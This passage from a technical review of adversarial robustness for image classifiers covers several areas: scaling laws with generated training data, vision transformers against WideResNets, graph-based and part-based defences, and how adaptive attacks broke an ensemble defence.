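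The guard is added to a one-step method whose loss penalises differences between the logits for the original and the attacked image. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the combination reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points, and none of its four runs collapsed. Pan lists 50.10% for NuAT, the best earlier one-step method, and 50.49% for PGD training with weight averaging. A run took 1.05 hours, about half as long as PGD training.

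Pan calculates that four successes in four runs are still compatible with a collapse rate of up to 53%. The guard also intervened in only one of the four. Without it, two of four runs had collapsed, to about 7.5%, but one of those two random seeds did not collapse in the guarded experiment, even without a reset. Pan acknowledges that small changes in the random numbers determine which runs collapse.

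The best evidence for the guard therefore comes from the only run that needed it. That run finished at 50.61% with a threshold of 8 points, but at 7.94% with a threshold of 10, which triggered the reset one epoch too late. Resetting the weights at a fixed epoch, without a detector, gave 49.99%, so the recovery came from the averaged weights.

The guard does not prevent failure with every training method. With plain FGSM training, the average eventually drifts too, and the guarded network reached only 38.34%. In another run, validation accuracy stayed high while accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack on the test set fell to about 26%. The guard would not have detected this failure, so a final test on separate images is still necessary.

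### Scores on the leaderboard

The CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench trace the development of these methods. None of the networks below used additional training images.

| Method | Year | Architecture | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 2017 | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| "Free" training | 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 | 86.11% | 41.47% |
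| TRADES | 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| One-step "fast" training | 2020 | PreActResNet-18 | 83.34% | 43.21% |
| PGD training with early stopping | 2020 | WideResNet-34-20 | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 2020 | WideResNet-34-10 | 85.36% | 56.17% |
| Decoupled KL loss | 2024 | WideResNet-34-10 | 85.31% | 57.09% |

The TRADES entry uses a budget of 0.031, or about 7.9/255, while most others use 8/255. If accuracy fell linearly as the budget grew, the smaller budget would raise TRADES's accuracy by about 0.4 points. That is slightly more than the gap between TRADES and early stopping, so the table does not show which of the two is better, especially since their networks differ in width.

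TRADES has a boundary error 11.3 points lower than that of the network of Mądry and colleagues (31.8% against 43.1%), but its natural error is 2.2 points higher (15.1% against 12.9%). On the same architecture, the decoupled loss later raised robust accuracy by another four points without reducing clean accuracy. The leaderboard's highest score, 73.71%, also depends on synthetic training images and a much larger network.

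### Other norms and budgets

Adversarial training targets one norm and one budget, and its benefit beyond them is limited. Mądry and colleagues found that accuracy at every smaller budget under the same norm was equal to or better than at the training budget. At larger budgets, their MNIST network, trained at 0.3, and Durgule's Fashion-MNIST network, trained at 0.1, soon lost their accuracy.

Robustness in one norm guarantees only limited robustness in another. A CIFAR-10 network that resisted every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255 would be guaranteed to resist ℓ2 changes only up to a length of 8/255, or 0.031, because an attacker may spend the whole ℓ2 budget on a single value. This is a sixteenth of the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Conversely, resistance to every ℓ2 change of up to 0.5 would guarantee resistance to ℓ∞ changes only up to 0.5/√3,072, or about 2.3/255, because an attacker may change all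 3,072 values in the image at once.

A network may do better than this guarantee. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, still had good accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 4.5, where the changes were large enough to confuse a person. But they tested this only with PGD, so the true robustness may be lower. Anyone who needs robustness under both norms should include both attacks in the inner maximisation and report robust accuracy for each.

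## Choosing training data, model size and backbone

Training data can matter more than the choice of loss. On RobustBench, a network trained with the decoupled KL loss on CIFAR-10's own images reaches 57.09% robust accuracy. A shallower network trained with the same loss and 20 million additional synthetic images reaches 67.73%.

### Why robustness takes more data and a larger network

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that robustness can require far more training examples than ordinary accuracy, whatever the learning algorithm. In their model, the data have two classes and d input values per example. Each value averages about 1 in one class and about −1 in the other, with random noise whose standard deviation is proportional to d^(1/4), so a single value reveals little about the class.

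One labelled example is still enough for an error rate of at most 1%. The learner uses the example's values as the weights of a linear classifier. These weights are mostly noise, but over many values the noise largely cancels while the signal adds up to about d.

An attacker can prevent this cancellation. As with the linear cat-and-dog classifier earlier, the attacker can shift the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and noise makes those weights large. Averaging n examples shrinks the noise by a factor of √n, which reduces the shift to roughly ε · d · d^(1/4)/√n. This falls below the signal once n exceeds about ε²√d, ignoring constants. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no algorithm can succeed with far fewer examples. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d, the robust error stays close to one half, the same as for a classifier that always gives the same answer.

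The gap grows with the size of the input. √d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 518 for an Inception v3 input. Photographs don't follow such a simple distribution, so these figures don't predict the gap for them. The gap also depends on the distribution. In a second model, where every value is +1 or −1, linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness, but rounding each value to +1 or −1 first removes the extra requirement. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, which may explain why robustness is so much easier to achieve on that dataset. On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues trained a network that fitted its training images almost perfectly under attack but scored only 47% on attacked test images.

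Robustness also requires a larger network. A classifier resists small changes to its input if it has a small Lipschitz constant, which is the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. According to the lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), the number of parameters required is inversely proportional to this constant.

### Unlabelled images

Labels are expensive, and Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved that in the first of these models the extra examples do not need them. An ordinary classifier is already accurate enough to supply labels, and robustness then requires only that the answer stay the same around each example. Their method, robust self-training, has three steps:

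1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label the unlabelled images.
3. Train a new network on both sets with an adversarial loss such as TRADES.

"Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness" used 500,000 extra training images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10. Its WideResNet-28-10 reached 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 53.08% for the original TRADES network, which is deeper but had no extra images. Ordinary self-training on the same images gave 0% accuracy under attack, so the extra data helped only when combined with adversarial training.

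On SVHN, Carmon and colleagues found that adding 531,000 images without labels raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and that restoring the true labels added at most one more point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) similarly reports that unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement that labelled ones gave.

The images have to be relevant to the task. In the theoretical model, the learner needs four times as many unlabelled examples in total if only half of them are relevant.

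### Generated images

80 Million Tiny Images contained offensive pictures, and its creators later withdrew it. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, showed that developers can do without it. They trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in many small steps, on only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They then used it to generate 100 million images, which they labelled with an ordinary classifier. A WideResNet-70-16 trained on both the original and generated images reached 66.10% robust accuracy, compared with 57.14% for the same architecture without generated images.

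This gain is surprising because the generator had seen no new photographs. Gowal and colleagues argue that cropping or masking an image produces another image close to it, whereas a generator can fill the gaps between training images. Even a crude generator helped. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to the pixels of each class and sampled a million extremely blurry images, which added 0.93 points when 80% of each batch was real. Their analysis requires an accurate labeller and a generator that can produce any realistic image but does not produce images adversarial to the labeller.

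Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, switched to a newer diffusion model, EDM, and changed little else. With 50 million generated images, the same WideResNet-70-16 architecture reached 70.69% robust accuracy. EDM had a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 1.82, compared with 3.28 for the older generator. FID is the usual measure of image quality; it compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. When they cut EDM's sampling from 20 steps to 5, its FID rose to 35.5, and the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 fell from 63.35% to about 57%.

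They also varied the number of generated images for a WideResNet-28-10 trained for 400 epochs:

| Generated images | Robust accuracy, best epoch | Robust accuracy, last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Robust overfitting disappears at about 500,000 generated images, and early stopping then hardly matters. Beyond that, more images help little unless the network is larger or trains for longer. With 20 million images and a larger batch, training for 2,400 epochs instead of 400 raised robust accuracy from 63.69% to 67.31%. An epoch here means 50,000 images, however many the generator has produced.

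The generator's training data can also limit the gain. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, robust accuracy was 21.56% without generated images. It rose to 23.40% with a million images from a generator trained only on TinyImageNet, and to 31.30% when the generator was trained on ImageNet.

### How much came from the larger networks

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, combined images from three generators and trained an even larger network.

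| Study | Added images | WideResNet | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 unlabelled | 28-10 | 36 million | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million generated | 28-10 | 36 million | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million generated | 70-16 | 267 million | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Wang, Pang and colleagues | 20 million generated | 28-10 | 36 million | 92.44% | 67.31% |
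| Wang, Pang and colleagues | 50 million generated | 70-16 | 267 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million generated | 82-8 | 79 million | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million generated | 94-16 | 366 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Of the 6.6 points between Carmon's result and Gowal's best, 3.9 came with no change of architecture and 2.7 with the larger network. The next 4.6 points came from better images and training on the same architecture. The last 3.0 points came from a mix of changes to the network, the images and the amount of training. Size alone was not decisive. The WideResNet-82-8 beat the WideResNet-70-16 by 0.9 points with less than a third of the parameters and about the same training compute, because it trained on more images.

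### A scaling law for robust accuracy

Bartoldson and colleagues derived such trade-offs from more than 200 training runs. Their formula predicts the TRADES loss on attacked test images from the number of parameters N, the number of training images D and the FID of the generator:

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + FID)^(−0.28)/D^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16.

More parameters reduce the first term and more images reduce the second, but only better images reduce the third. A separate regression converts the loss L into robust accuracy as 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L. For the WideResNet-94-16, with 366 million parameters, 500 million training images (some of them repeats) and an FID of about 1.65, the terms are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561. The predicted accuracy is 73.7% under a 40-step PGD attack. Accuracy under this attack is usually about a point higher than under AutoAttack, so the measured 73.71% under AutoAttack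 is about a point better than predicted.

By the same formula, doubling the size of this network would add about 0.7 points and doubling the number of images about 0.8. An infinitely large network with unlimited images of this quality would level off at about 84%. The predicted plateau near 90% assumes a perfect generator, with an FID of 0. Even with perfect images, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 graphics processors, compared with a little over 10²¹ operations for their best network.

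For a fixed compute budget, they recommend growing the network and the number of images at about the same rate if the images are good. A network half the optimal size needs only about 10% more training compute to reach the same loss, and then takes less compute to run.

The plateau is much less certain than the recommendations, because estimating it requires extrapolating over nearly nine orders of magnitude of compute. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a formula with a minimum loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the plateau to about 87%. All their runs used WideResNets on CIFAR-10. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) derived a separate scaling law and also found that extra compute improves adversarial training less than ordinary training.

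### Attacked images that also fool people

Bartoldson and colleagues then tested whether people could beat the predicted plateau. Three members of their team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that the WideResNet-94-16 had got wrong. On average, they got about 64% right. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the plateau.

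The team judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning they no longer fitted their labels. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack produced a recognisable object of the wrong class, such as a dog where the original showed a horse. A budget of 8/255 therefore does not always preserve the true label, although the benchmark assumes it does.

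Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%. This correction could only raise the score, because the team looked for invalid images only among the network's errors. The human figure of 90.46% may also match the plateau partly by coincidence. It comes from three people who knew the dataset, tested on images designed to fool one particular network. They also made some mistakes on the unaltered versions.

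### Convolutional networks and vision transformers on CIFAR-10

The backbone is the main architecture of a classifier. WideResNets have long been the usual choice for robust CIFAR-10 networks, and changes to their design have brought modest gains. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, propose three rules for convolutional networks:

- Keep the ratio of width to depth within a certain range.
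- Begin with overlapping convolutions instead of separate patches.
- Use smooth activation functions, and add squeeze-and-excitation blocks, which adjust the weight of each feature channel.

Trained with 50 million generated images, the modified WideResNet-70-16 reached 71.07% robust accuracy, only 0.38 points above the plain version. The design rules behind the modification made a larger difference on ImageNet, where they raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet-101 from 39.78% to 46.26%.

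A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into patches and uses attention to relate every patch to every other. Early robust ViTs did poorly on small datasets. The best entry from *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reaches 57.58% robust accuracy on RobustBench, even with extra training data. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) notes that researchers had not yet systematically studied how to train ViTs adversarially, so these early results may underrate them.

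In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained ViTs on the 50 million images that Wang, Pang and colleagues had generated. After 2,000 epochs, a ViT-B/2 with 85 million parameters reached 71.31%, compared with 70.69% for the WideResNet-70-16, which has three times as many parameters. A ViT-L/2 with 302 million parameters reached 72.17% after 2,000 epochs and 74.97% after 10,000, which is 1.26 points above the leaderboard's top entry, a WideResNet-94-16 trained on 500 million better images with fewer repeats.

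The scaling law predicts about 73% accuracy under PGD for a WideResNet with as many parameters as the ViT-L/2. The ViT scores higher under a stronger attack, which suggests that the law describes one family of networks rather than a general limit.

The choice of optimiser matters a lot for ViTs. The ViT-B/2 reached a clean accuracy of 75.06% with SGD, the usual optimiser for WideResNets, and 94.35% with the newer Lion. Lion barely changed the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 (67.42% against 67.31%), so it does not explain the ViTs' advantage. Wu and colleagues also found that a TRADES weight of β = 3 worked best for ViTs, while Wang, Pang and colleagues had found that 5 worked best for WideResNets.

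### ImageNet and web-scale training

On ImageNet, small changes to a network's first layers, known as the stem, can improve robustness. A standard ViT or ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional network) cuts the image into separate patches in one step. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) replaced this step with several convolutions. This improved robustness to the ℓ∞ attacks used in training, and improved it even more for ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, which were not used in training. ConvNeXt with this stem gave the best ℓ∞ results across model sizes, while ViT with the stem generalised best to the other norms.

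Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, went from about a million training images to more than a billion. Their method, AdvXL, makes this affordable by doing most of the training on small images with weak attacks:

1. Pre-train on images reduced to 112 or 84 pixels a side, with one or two PGD steps.
2. Fine-tune for a much shorter time on images of at least 224 pixels a side, with three PGD steps.

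Web images have captions but no class labels, so AdvXL trains the network to match each attacked image to its caption. A fixed text encoder from CLIP, a model of images and text, first turns the caption into a list of numbers.

In a test with a ViT-B/16, reducing the pre-training images to 112 pixels cut pre-training compute by 75% and lowered robust accuracy after fine-tuning by only two points. Without fine-tuning, accuracy under PGD was 39.3% instead of 52.5%.

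The largest network, a ViT-g/14 with about a billion parameters, reached 71.0% robust accuracy at 4/255, with 12 times the compute of the previous best network. These are AutoAttack results on 5,000 ImageNet test images:

| Network | Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 78.0% | 58.5% |
| ConvNeXt-L, convolutional stem, tested at 320 pixels | ImageNet | 78.2% | 59.4% |
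| Swin-L (a transformer) | ImageNet | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| ViT-H/14, AdvXL | ImageNet and a billion web images | 83.9% | 69.8% |
| ViT-g/14, AdvXL | ImageNet and a billion web images | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The networks in the two ConvNeXt rows differ in training length, starting weights and test resolution as well as in stem, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the stem.

Wang, Li and colleagues found that data and model size need to increase together. Under PGD, a ViT-H/14 was only 0.2 points more robust than the smaller ViT-L/16 when both were trained on ImageNet, but 2.2 points more robust when both were trained on a dataset ten times as large. The best backbone also depended on scale. A base-sized ConvNeXt beat a ViT on ImageNet by 54.2% to 52.5%, but with 400 million web images added, a large ViT beat a large ConvNeXt by 62.2% to 58.5%.

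The highest robust accuracies in these studies, all from 2024 and 2025, are:

| Dataset and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | ViT-L/2 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | ViT-L/2 | 97.00% | 86.06% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | ViT-L/2 | 82.45% | 44.07% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | ViT-g/14 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

### Large datasets without white-box tests

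*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. It tests them with six kinds of black-box attack but no white-box attacks. Model size affected robustness more than the amount of data did. For CLIP ViT-L/14 models, the average attack success rate stayed between 35.3% and 38.9% across five training datasets of roughly 400 million to over 2 billion images. With one of these datasets, the rate was 47.9% for the smaller ViT-B/16 and 37.9% for the ViT-L/14.

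These results do not predict white-box robustness. In Carmon's experiment, ordinary self-training on half a million extra images did not protect the network from white-box attacks.

### What to choose for a given compute budget

For WideResNets on CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate the training compute as 7,822 · N · D operations. The times below assume one H100 running at the speed implied by their 3,000-year estimate. Real training is slower, and generating the images takes additional time.

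| WideResNet | Generated images | Operations | Ideal time on one H100 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28-10, 400 epochs | 1 million | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 4 hours | 63.35% |
| 28-10, 2,400 epochs | 20 million | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 22 hours | 67.31% |
| 82-8 | 300 million | 2 × 10²⁰ | 6 days | 71.59% |
| 94-16 | 300 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 40 days | 73.71% |

Each step costs roughly six or seven times as much as the one before and adds two to four points.

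On a small budget (one graphics processor for a few days), the first step is to check whether RobustBench has a network with public weights for the same dataset and threat model. Otherwise, a good choice is a WideResNet-28-10 trained on the original images and about a million good generated ones. If the classifier has to be smaller, a PreActResNet-18 reaches 56.66% with a million generated images and 58.50% with 100 million. For a dataset without a good generator, relevant unlabelled images are the best alternative. With fewer than about 500,000 extra images, early stopping is still worth using.

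With a **medium budget** (four to eight data-centre processors for days or weeks), it is better to use the compute for more images and longer training before enlarging the network. The WideResNet-82-8 and the ViT-B/2 both exceed 71% with about 80 million parameters. The WideResNet is the safer choice if there is no time to tune a new optimiser. On ImageNet, a ConvNeXt with a convolutional stem is a sensible starting point.

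**Large budget (a cluster).** A large ViT suits this budget, with the amount of data increased to match. At the speed Wu and colleagues report, their ViT-L/2 took about 43 hours to train on a TPU v4-256, part of a cluster of Google's AI chips. For ImageNet-sized pictures, AdvXL's two-stage training is the better choice, because training at full resolution with strong attacks throughout would take about 20 times as much compute.

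## Graph-based and other structured architectures

The networks described so far get their robustness from training on attacked images. Other designs are meant to get it from the structure of the network. In these, the answer may depend on how the parts of an object fit together, on similar images, or on agreement between several scales. An attacker then has to change all of these relations consistently, so small pixel changes should matter less.

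A graph can represent such relations as edges that join pairs of nodes. In an image classifier, a node may be a whole image or a single location within one, and an edge usually joins two nodes with similar features. A graph neural network uses message passing, in which each node combines its neighbours' feature values and uses the result to update its own. If an attack has pushed one node's value down to 0.2 while its three neighbours hold 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, an equal average over all four gives 0.725, which undoes most of the damage.

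Combining information from neighbouring nodes only works if they are the right neighbours. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) describes attacks that flip a node's prediction by changing a few edges and features around it. An attacker who can only edit pixels cannot change the edges directly, but can do so indirectly if the network computes its edges from the pixels.

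### Averaging over similar images

Svoboda, Masci and colleagues (2018), in *PeerNets*, added graph layers to ordinary convolutional networks. The layers compare each image with a set of other images, called peers. *Graphs as Tools to Improve Deep Learning Methods* (2021) describes the aim as filtering away the adversarial noise. At each location in the image, a layer works as follows:

1. Take the feature vector that the previous layer has computed for this location.
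2. Compare it with the feature vectors of all locations in all peer images, and keep the ten nearest by cosine distance.
3. Give each of the ten an attention score, which a small learned layer computes from the two vectors. The scores are positive and add up to 1.
4. Replace the location's own vector with the average of the ten, weighted by these scores.

The new vector is x̃ = α₁x₁ + … + α₁₀x₁₀, where x₁ to x₁₀ are the neighbours' vectors and α₁ to α₁₀ are their scores. During training, the peers are the other images in the batch. At test time, the network uses 50 peers for CIFAR-10 and 500 for CIFAR-100, and it can average its output over several random sets of peers.

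Svoboda and colleagues put two such layers into a ResNet-32 and compared it with the plain network on CIFAR-10. They report fooling rates, the share of images whose predicted label changes under attack:

| Attack | ε | ResNet-32 | With peer layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack, targeted | 0.1 | 16% | 3% |
| Gradient attack, untargeted | 0.1 | 59% | 22% |
| FGSM, targeted | 0.1 | 23% | 8% |
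| FGSM, untargeted | 0.01 | 71.1% | 17.7% |
| FGSM, untargeted | 0.1 | 89.7% | 61.6% |
| FGSM, untargeted | 1.0 | 98.9% | 91.2% |

They also computed universal perturbations, single patterns that an attacker adds to every image. The strongest one they tried on CIFAR-10 had a tenth of the norm of an average image. It reduced the plain network's accuracy from 92.7% to 22.7% and the peer network's from 89.3% to 70.0%. A version of the peer network with twice as many feature maps in its later layers recovered 1.4 points of clean accuracy but was nine points less accurate under this perturbation.

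The attacks were too weak to support a claim of white-box robustness. The untargeted gradient attack failed on 41% of images even against the plain ResNet-32. On a scale from 0 to 1, its budget of 0.1 is about 25/255, roughly three times the 8/255 at which an undefended network on RobustBench has 0.0% accuracy. Single-step FGSM also fooled both networks more often than the gradient attack did. A universal perturbation is weaker still, because the attacker cannot adapt it to each image. The comparison does show that the peer layers make these particular attacks less effective, but training takes about twice as long per image, and classification takes almost four times as long with 100 peers.

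### Averaging over the batch

*Mini-batch graphs for robust image classification* (Mondal, Jain and Siddiqi, 2021) uses whole images as the nodes of a graph. A ResNet-50 without its final layer turns each image in a batch into a feature vector. The graph layer connects each image to the k images with the most similar vectors (k = 16 for CIFAR-10 and k = 4 for CIFAR-100). It averages the neighbours' features and combines the result with the image's own features, for example by concatenating them or adding them with fixed weights. One variant randomly drops either the image's own features or those of its neighbours during training, so that the network learns to use both.

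The graph improved clean accuracy slightly, from 94.69% to 95.24% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.48% to 75.29% on CIFAR-100. Mondal and colleagues also prove that it improves robustness. If the network averages an image's features with those of k neighbours, the image contributes only 1/(k + 1) of the average, so a change in its features shifts the logits by 1/(k + 1) as much as in the same network without a graph.

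But the proof assumes that the neighbours stay the same under attack. Suppose the cat logit exceeds the dog logit by 1 for a cat picture and for each of its 16 neighbours, and an attack changes the picture's own difference to −5. With the same neighbours, the average difference is (16 − 5)/17, or about 0.65, and the answer is still "cat". If the attack also moves the picture's features close to those of dogs, its neighbours become 16 dog pictures. If each of these has a difference of −1, the average is (−16 − 5)/17, or about −1.24, and the answer is "dog". The graph then helps the attacker, because unaltered images contribute 16 of the 21 points in favour of "dog".

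### Neighbour selection and the choice of peers

Choosing the nearest neighbours is a discrete step. A small change to the image usually leaves the same neighbours selected, but occasionally swaps one for another, so the derivative of the choice is zero almost everywhere, as with rounding. An attacker can still differentiate through the rest of the graph layer, but the two designs differ in how much of the gradient remains.

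A PeerNets layer discards each location's own vector after finding its neighbours, so the image can affect the output only through the choice of neighbours and the attention scores. Gradients pass only through the scores, and an ordinary gradient attack therefore uses only a small part of the image's influence. Svoboda and colleagues do not discuss this, but they noticed that successful perturbations put strong noise into the background, and suggested that it was meant to fool the neighbour search. An adaptive attack could use BPDA to replace the choice of ten neighbours with a soft weighting of all peer locations in the backward pass, and EOT to average over random sets of peers.

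Mini-batch graphs keep the image's own features, so the gradient has a direct path to the pixels. An attacker can also avoid differentiating through the neighbour selection by altering the image until its features match those of a training image from another class, so that the selection returns the wrong neighbours. Tramèr and colleagues used the same kind of feature matching to break a generative classifier.

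The attacker's control over the peers also differs between designs. In a PeerNet, the defender picks the peers, and a white-box attacker may know the pool but cannot add to it. Mondal and colleagues describe two settings. In one, the network classifies each test image together with training images, which the defender controls. In the other, all images in the batch are test images, so an attacker who submits several can choose some of the neighbours, including neighbours of other people's images. A threat model for this second setting must state how many images in a batch the attacker controls.

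No one appears to have published an adaptive test of PeerNets since the original paper. Mondal and colleagues tested mini-batch graphs with two black-box attacks, simBA and Bandits-TD, which query the network repeatedly without using its weights or gradients. RobustBench lists neither design. Both should therefore count as untested against a capable white-box attacker. More recent work, such as *SIFT-Graph* (2025), again uses graphs of image features.

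### Teaching a network about parts

People may recognise an object partly from its components, such as the head, legs and tail of a dog. *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness* (2022) applied this idea in a model called ROCK, which marks the parts it finds for each possible class and then scores how well they fit that class. The scoring step is not differentiable, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PartImageNet++ Dataset*, warn that this may cause ROCK's robustness to be overestimated. Capsule networks, an older design with a similar aim, use groups of neurons to represent parts. The ROCK paper cites two studies that found capsule networks no more robust than ordinary networks.

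Li and colleagues avoid the problem by using parts only in training. Fifty annotators spent about 8,000 hours outlining parts on ImageNet training images, and the final dataset covers 100 images in each of the 1,000 classes. A segmentation network trained on these outlines then labelled the parts in the remaining training images. The classifier itself is a ResNet-50 with small extra layers attached to its last three blocks. During adversarial training, these layers predict the parts, and the total loss is

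L = L_cls + λ · L_seg,

where L_cls is the classification loss on the attacked image, L_seg the loss for the predicted parts, and λ = 1. After training, the developers remove the extra layers and keep an ordinary ResNet-50. It has no new step that could block a gradient, so AutoAttack is as suitable as for any other adversarially trained network.

On 10,000 ImageNet validation images, the results were:

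| Attack | Adversarial training | With part labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% | 67.8% |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 38.1% | 39.1% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 12.6% | 13.6% |
| ℓ2, 2 | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| ℓ1, 75 | 5.0% | 6.2% |

Accuracy rose in every row, which makes a real effect likely, although the gain at the training budget is only one point and each figure near 38% has a standard error of about half a point. The gain also depends on design details. Versions that predicted parts from fewer blocks, or left out the connections from later to earlier blocks, scored between 36.9% and 37.1% at 4/255, below the network without part labels. Training on the hand-made outlines alone reduced robust accuracy to 33.0%, possibly because the network overfitted the annotated images. A two-stage model, which classifies from the predicted parts as ROCK does, reached 38.7% but needed more than twice as many parameters.

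### Competing neurons and stable dynamics

Other designs impose structure on the features inside the network. In a k-winners-take-all network, each layer keeps only its k largest values and sets the rest to zero. As the image changes, different values are kept, and the output jumps. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, describe the purpose as suppressing features that an attacker can easily exploit. However, the jumps mainly made gradients useless, and stronger attacks lowered the leaderboard network's accuracy to 7.40% and a ResNet-18's to 0.16%. The ResNet-18 had also been adversarially trained, so the added structure apparently made it less robust than adversarial training alone would have.

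The neural ODE network on RobustBench adds a differential equation block to an adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16. The equation is meant to bring the features to a stable equilibrium, so that an image and a slightly altered copy end up in nearly the same state. Clean accuracy rose from 92.23% to 93.73%, but the transfer attack described earlier brought robust accuracy below that of the WideResNet alone. The block gives no protection if the layers before it have already moved the attacked image's features to a region that settles at another class's equilibrium.

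### Combining scales and layers

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. With a little adversarial training, the figures rose to 78% and 51%, above every entry then on the leaderboard.

The design is inspired by the human eye, which constantly makes small movements and sees the same object at different levels of sharpness. The network receives four copies of each image at once, with resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, all scaled back to the original size. Each copy gets random noise, a shift of up to three pixels and small changes of contrast and colour. Simple classifiers attached to several layers of a ResNet-152 then make separate predictions. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that when an attack changes the final layer's prediction from dog to car, the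 predictions from earlier layers often remain dog.

A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions so that no single layer can dominate. Suppose three layers give these logits for a cat picture, and an attack has fooled only layer C:

| | Cat | Dog | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Layer B | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Layer C | 1 | 20 | 0 |

The mean is 3.3 for cat and 8.3 for dog, so averaging gives the wrong answer. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest logit from its row, then the highest remaining value in each column from that column. The cat column becomes 0, 0 and −19, and the dog column −2, −2 and 0. CrossMax then takes the median of each column, or in some versions the k-th highest value. The medians are 0 for cat and −2 for dog and frog, so the answer is "cat".

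Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its official code. Their CIFAR-10 network scored 61.8% under AutoAttack, less than the published 72%, which came from larger models and longer training. Before designing an attack, they ran two checks for gradient masking. First, they plotted the loss around an image and found sharp spikes, but the loss became much smoother when they held the random choices constant. They then replaced the final layer with one that guarantees every image a nearby adversarial example. The original attack should have succeeded every time, but it succeeded on only 60% of images.

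They built the attack in stages and measured its effect on 100 test images:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy with the mean in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more random draws, tuned steps and a logit-based loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
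| Best of this and a similar attack with APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Replacing CrossMax with a mean when computing the attack had the largest effect on CIFAR-10. CrossMax resists attacks that fool one layer, but images that fool the average of all layers often also fool CrossMax. With only 100 images, the standard error is about three points, far too small to explain the gap between this result and the original claim. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues could not test the adversarially trained version because its developers had not released the model or its training code.

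The defence had looked unusually convincing because attacks on it produced recognisable changes, such as cat-like features when the target was "cat". Fort and Lakshminarayanan had proposed that a model with such interpretable attacks will also be robust. Many robust networks have this property, but this defence had it despite very little robustness, as did ME-Net before it.

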